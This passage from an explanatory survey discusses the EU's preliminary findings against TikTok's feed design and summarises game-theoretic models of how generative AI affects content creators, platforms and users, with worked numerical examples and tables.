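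The European Commission issued further preliminary findings in its TikTok case in July, on the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 6 November, it added a finding on "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image to people who have already watched some (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). In early December 2026, all of these findings were still preliminary, and TikTok was under no order to change its design.

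If the Commission made only TikTok change, the third row of the table suggests that users might gain a little, TikTok might lose time to Reels and Shorts, and those services could become more aggressive without losing users. Isola notes that the law's duties to assess and reduce risks also apply to other very large platforms with similar feeds, so a final decision against TikTok would put pressure on them too. But the Commission enforces these duties company by company. The law lists possible measures, such as adapting a service's design or its recommender, but lets each platform choose among them, so rivals could keep a feature after TikTok had dropped it. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues for clear binding rules on design instead of quick fixes, partly because many leading platforms share the same features. The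 model supports common rules, at least where rivals compete for time that users have already set aside for social media.

Changes to recommenders are harder to get right than changes to scrolling, because creators respond to them. A limit on repeated similar videos could protect someone caught in a run of depressive content, but unless it applied only to certain subjects, it would also shrink the audience of creators who serve harmless niches. In Lin and colleagues' model, a bonus for variety made creators more alike. To learn how a change affects content, a regulator would have to track what creators make afterward as well as what users watch.

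## How does generative AI change the competition?

The rules in the last section are meant to encourage better work from creators for whom good work is costly. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, video or music on request, changes the situation in two ways. Anyone can now make a passable item for almost nothing. An AI service can also answer a user directly from what it has learned from creators' work, in which case the creator gets no view.

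When generative AI makes content easier to produce, the effect resembles a sudden increase in the number of creators, which helped the travel fans in the earlier example. The models so far don't include platforms that use AI to answer users directly. In those models, a platform with no creators had nothing to show.

### Human creators against an AI rival

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, model an AI whose strength depends on the people it competes with. Each creator chooses an amount of content $x_i$, which counts both quality and quantity, and $s$ is the total from all human creators. The AI produces $\alpha s^b$, where $\alpha$ measures how efficiently it uses human work and $b$, between 0 and 1, how fast its output grows with that work. The audience is $\mu s^d$, with $d$ also between 0 and 1. Everyone gets a share of it in proportion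 to their content, so a creator earns

$$u_i = \mu s^d \cdot \frac{x_i}{s + \alpha s^b} - c_i x_i^{\rho},$$

where the last term is the cost of production. If $b \ge d$, the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, and creators who follow standard learning rules reach it.

In the simplest case, the audience is fixed ($d = 0$), the AI's output is proportional to human output ($b = 1$), and creators are identical, with costs proportional to $x_i^2$. The AI then takes a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the audience. At $\alpha = 1$ it takes half, each creator's profit halves, and human content falls by 29%. At $\alpha = 3$ it takes three quarters, and human content falls by half.

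Yao and colleagues prove that in large markets the AI lowers human content by at most a constant factor, which doesn't depend on the size of the audience or the number of creators. They see this as symbiosis rather than conflict. But the factor grows without limit as $\alpha$ does, and coexistence is partly built into the model, since its AI learns only from current human work and would produce nothing if people stopped. An AI trained on decades of archives could carry on for some time. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) finds a bleaker outcome in some domains, where people eventually stop creating on every topic and the best a creator can do is delay that moment and earn as much as possible before it.

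### When every creator can use AI

Yao and colleagues also consider the case where each creator can replace manual work with AI for free. On a single topic, and under a condition on how fast AI output and audiences grow, an equilibrium exists in which the least efficient creators switch to AI and the rest keep working manually. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost all creators switch.

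Suppose ten equally skilled creators share a fixed audience worth 1, manual content costs $x_i^2$, and one AI user produces a tenth as much as all the manual creators together. In one equilibrium, four creators use AI:

| | No AI | Four of ten use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | 2.12 | 1.34 |
| All content | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Profit of a manual creator | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| Profit of an AI user | – | 0.071 |

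Every creator gains, because they had been spending heavily to take shares of a fixed audience from one another. Users get 12% less content, even though AI content is free to make. The four creators who switch to AI no longer produce anything it can learn from, and its output doesn't make up for what they used to produce.

With several topics, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In one example from the paper, creator A adopts AI, and B responds by working less. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to manual work. That makes AI attractive to B, and the cycle continues.

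In simulations with five topics of different popularity, creators first concentrated on the popular ones but moved to niches once the AI learned fast enough. The AI is strongest on popular topics because they have the most human content.

### How an AI service can leave users worse off

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen drivers' journeys. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) proves that adding an AI service can similarly leave users worse off when it competes with a forum where people answer one another's questions. The AI becomes less useful as its training data age, and the forum becomes less useful as people leave it. The AI's owner earns money from each user and decides when to pay for retraining.

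In a small case from one of the proofs, the AI is worth $3 \times 0.5^t$ to a user $t$ rounds after training, and the forum is worth $1 - p$ when a share $p$ of users use the AI. In each round, users choose the service that was better in the previous round.

1. Everyone starts on the AI, which is worth 3. The forum would have been worth 1 with everyone on it.
2. The forum is now empty and worth nothing. The AI is worth 1.5, then 0.75, then less, but always more than nothing, so nobody goes back.
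3. The owner keeps every user without retraining, so it never retrains.

| Rounds | AI's value in the latest round | Total benefit with the AI | Total benefit with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 6 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 6.00 | 20 |

After six rounds, users have done worse than they would have without the AI. From the third round on, they would gain by returning to the forum together, but a person who returned alone would find nobody there. The students who wanted everyone to quit TikTok were in a similar position. If the owner retrained in every round, users would get 60 over 20 rounds, ten times what they get now, and the ratio has no upper limit as the number of rounds grows.

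Taitler and Ben-Porat also consider users who choose less decisively, so that some always stay on the forum. If retraining costs more than it could ever earn back, the owner still never retrains, and over enough rounds users end up worse off than without the AI. If retraining is cheaper and the two value functions are the same as in the small case, the owner trains in seven of 20 rounds to win people back, and users end up better off than without the AI. The model leaves out competition between AI services, which could have the same effect because a freshly trained rival would take every user from a stale one. Searching the web for each answer keeps an AI more current, but only if people continue to write answers. Taitler and Ben-Porat cite a 2023 study that found people moving from the programming forum Stack Overflow to ChatGPT.

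A regulator could limit the time between training runs. In the small case, retraining at least every five rounds would be enough, because the AI provides 5.81 over five rounds and the forum would have provided 5.

### Paying for content that AI tends to miss

A platform can also lose when its creators rely on AI. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026), each creator has a preferred style and can either make an item in that style at a cost or accept whatever a free AI produces. The platform can't tell the two kinds of item apart.

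Suppose half of the users want pictures of common dog breeds and half want rare ones, and creators' preferences are split the same way. The AI draws a common breed 80% of the time. Let total engagement be 1 when supply matches tastes, with the platform and the creators each taking half of the revenue. In a version of the model where engagement with each style grows with the square root of its supply, all creators use AI if making a picture manually costs 0.35. Total engagement then falls by only 5%, but engagement falls by 37% among fans of rare breeds and rises by 26% among the others.

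Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue passes a threshold. Undersupplied styles earn the most per item, so they get the bonus. A creator who prefers rare breeds can earn it every time by working manually but only one time in five with AI, so the scheme needs no AI detector.

The paper shows that such a bonus can raise both engagement and the platform's profit, but it isn't always profitable. In the dog example, a nearly even supply would require a bonus of about 0.43 on almost half of all items. This would cost the platform 0.21 and bring in less than 0.03, so the platform is better off leaving fans of rare breeds underserved.

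### Paying creators for training data

Paying creators for training data can reduce their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace, such as a stock photography site, with a stronger creator and a weaker one. Buyers' tastes lie along a line between the two. The platform sets one price for creators' work and another for an AI that learns from both creators and matches any taste exactly. A creator who can't cover the cost of taking part leaves and withdraws their training data.

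If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to leave the weaker creator enough sales to stay. Once it shares AI revenue, the data payments keep that creator on the platform, so it can raise the price of creators' work and steer buyers to the AI. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, creators keeping half of the revenue from their sales, and a participation cost of 0.025 for the weaker creator, the model gives:

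| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI revenue shared equally with creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose the AI | – | 60% | 95% |
| Creators' total income | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Platform's profit | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

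The AI has the same quality and price in the last two columns. More buyers get exactly the style they want, but they pay the full value of that match in the AI's price. Creators' income more than triples compared with unpaid training, although one of them no longer sells anything. The fall in buyers' benefit depends on the platform's power to set prices, so it may not occur in a free feed or in a market with a rival seller.

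### Creators who can refuse to share

In Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, creators choose both the quality of their work and whether the platform's AI may use it. The platform pays a fraction $\rho$ of its AI revenue to those who share, in proportion to the quality they contribute. When everyone else shares, a creator with quality $x_i$ gains from sharing if

$$\rho > \frac{x_i}{x_i + (1+\alpha)X},$$

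where $X$ is the total quality of the others' work and $\alpha$ is again the AI's efficiency. Large creators are harder to persuade because they lose more when the AI improves. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a star with quality 10 among ten creators with quality 1 would want at least 40% of the AI revenue, while each of the small creators would share for 3.4%.

Sharing content with the AI can be a prisoner's dilemma for creators. With ten equal creators, a payment of 20% of the AI's revenue is enough to make sharing each creator's best choice, regardless of what the others do. But when they all share, the AI takes a third of the audience and the creators receive only a fifth of what it earns from that audience, so each creator's revenue falls by 27%. With more creators, a smaller payment is enough to get everyone to share.

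Low payments also weaken creators' incentive to produce good work. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, among identical creators who all share, total quality rises with $\rho$. This gives the platform some reason to pay more, since human content is what attracts users in this model. The main version of the model rates content on a single quality scale, so it doesn't show how sharing affects variety.

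Creators may also work less because AI lets them build on what others have made. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) show in *Content Creation with Spillovers* that there may then be no pure equilibrium, whether the platform gives all attention to the best item or divides it in proportion to quality. They propose giving each creator a fixed maximum share of attention, multiplied by the quality achieved, so that one creator's reward doesn't fall when another improves.

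Suppose there are two creators, each with a maximum share of one half. A creator who makes effort $e$, between 0 and 1, produces work of quality $e(0.4 + 0.6e')$, where $e'$ is the other creator's effort. Full effort costs 0.3. If both make full effort, each earns 0.5 and keeps 0.2 after that cost. If neither makes any effort, a creator who switched to full effort alone would earn 0.2 and lose 0.1 overall. Both outcomes are equilibria, so creators may not reach the one that is best for everyone, even though such an equilibrium has been proved to exist.

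### Competing to be cited

Publishers compete to be among the sources an AI search service uses to answer a question. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon et al., 2026) represents each document as a point in space. The AI's answer is a weighted average of its own knowledge and the documents closest to the question. Publishers earn credit for documents that resemble the answer and incur a penalty for moving away from what they originally wrote.

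If the document closest to the generated answer gets all the credit, there may be no pure equilibrium. Either of two tied publishers can win by moving slightly closer, and a publisher who is well ahead can save effort by moving back toward the original text. Changing a document may also change the answer itself, whereas a search query stays fixed. In simulations, publishers usually stopped changing their documents when credit was spread more smoothly, although only a narrow family of linear rules guarantees this.

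Dekel and colleagues measure user welfare by how well the answer fits the question and how well the citations fit the answer. In some cases, stable rules did much worse than unstable ones. The incentive to resemble the answer pulls publishers toward one point, which may reduce variety. However, the model covers one question at a time, and publishers might still spread out over different questions.

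### Markets of generative models

Many services license a generative model instead of building their own. In Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), *Market Games for Generative Models*, each platform picks one model from a common pool, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. Platforms may all choose the same model, choose different models and split the users, or keep switching models indefinitely.

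Wei and colleagues show that giving platforms another model to choose from can lower average user welfare. In one of their examples, two platforms choose between two models and serve two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. At equilibrium the platforms choose different models, and average user welfare is 0.85. Adding a third model can lower average welfare to 0.84.

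Adding a third model that scores 0.91 for the first group and 0.77 for the second would take the market from two models to one. The platform using model 1 switches first, because model 3 serves the first group slightly better. The other platform then switches too, because it gains more by serving half of all users with model 3 than by serving the whole second group with model 2. The second group's score drops from 0.80 to 0.77. The loss is small, and a different new model could have helped, but the example shows that having more models to choose from does not necessarily give users more variety.

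### Sameness or affordable niches

Cheaper production should help small audiences if nothing else changes. Suppose a video costs as much to make as 30 views bring in. Then nobody will make travel videos for 20 fans, however many creators there are. If AI cuts the cost to what five views bring in, a creator who serves those fans makes a profit.

This argument depends on creators being able to direct the AI toward what travel fans want. Luo and colleagues assume perfect control in their main analysis, so every taste gets a match. Chaimanowong assumes that an item made without effort comes out however the AI makes it and that customizing it takes work, so common styles fill the platform. They therefore disagree largely about how much effort it takes to get something unusual from an AI, and better tools should favour Luo and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion.

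AI can also have both effects at once, making it worthwhile to cover more topics while making the items on each topic more alike. Average similarity could then rise or fall, as explained earlier.

The evidence on variety is mixed. Doshi and Hauser, cited by Chaimanowong, found that AI makes individual works more creative but less diverse as a group. The Danish news study mentioned earlier found that AI-driven imitation can increase diversity. Neither result settles what happens on a platform where creators respond to a ranking. Chaimanowong also cites work by Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) in which creators who did not adopt AI lost the most attention. If those creators leave, variety could fall even if it has not done so yet.

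Estimates of how much AI-made content a platform carries depend heavily on the detector. According to Chaimanowong, existing detectors often fail on output from unfamiliar models or on resized or rotated files, and a screenshot can remove some of the labels that AI companies attach. Suppose a detector flags 12% of a platform's videos and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones. If it catches 70% of AI videos, the true share is about 11%. If it catches only 40%, because it misses more of the output from newer models, the true share is 20%.

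AI-made videos' share of uploads can also differ greatly from their share of views. If 20% of videos are AI-made but each gets a tenth as many views as a human-made one, they account for 2.4% of viewing. To judge whether AI narrows what users see, researchers would need to weight videos by views and compare similar creators with and without access to the tools.
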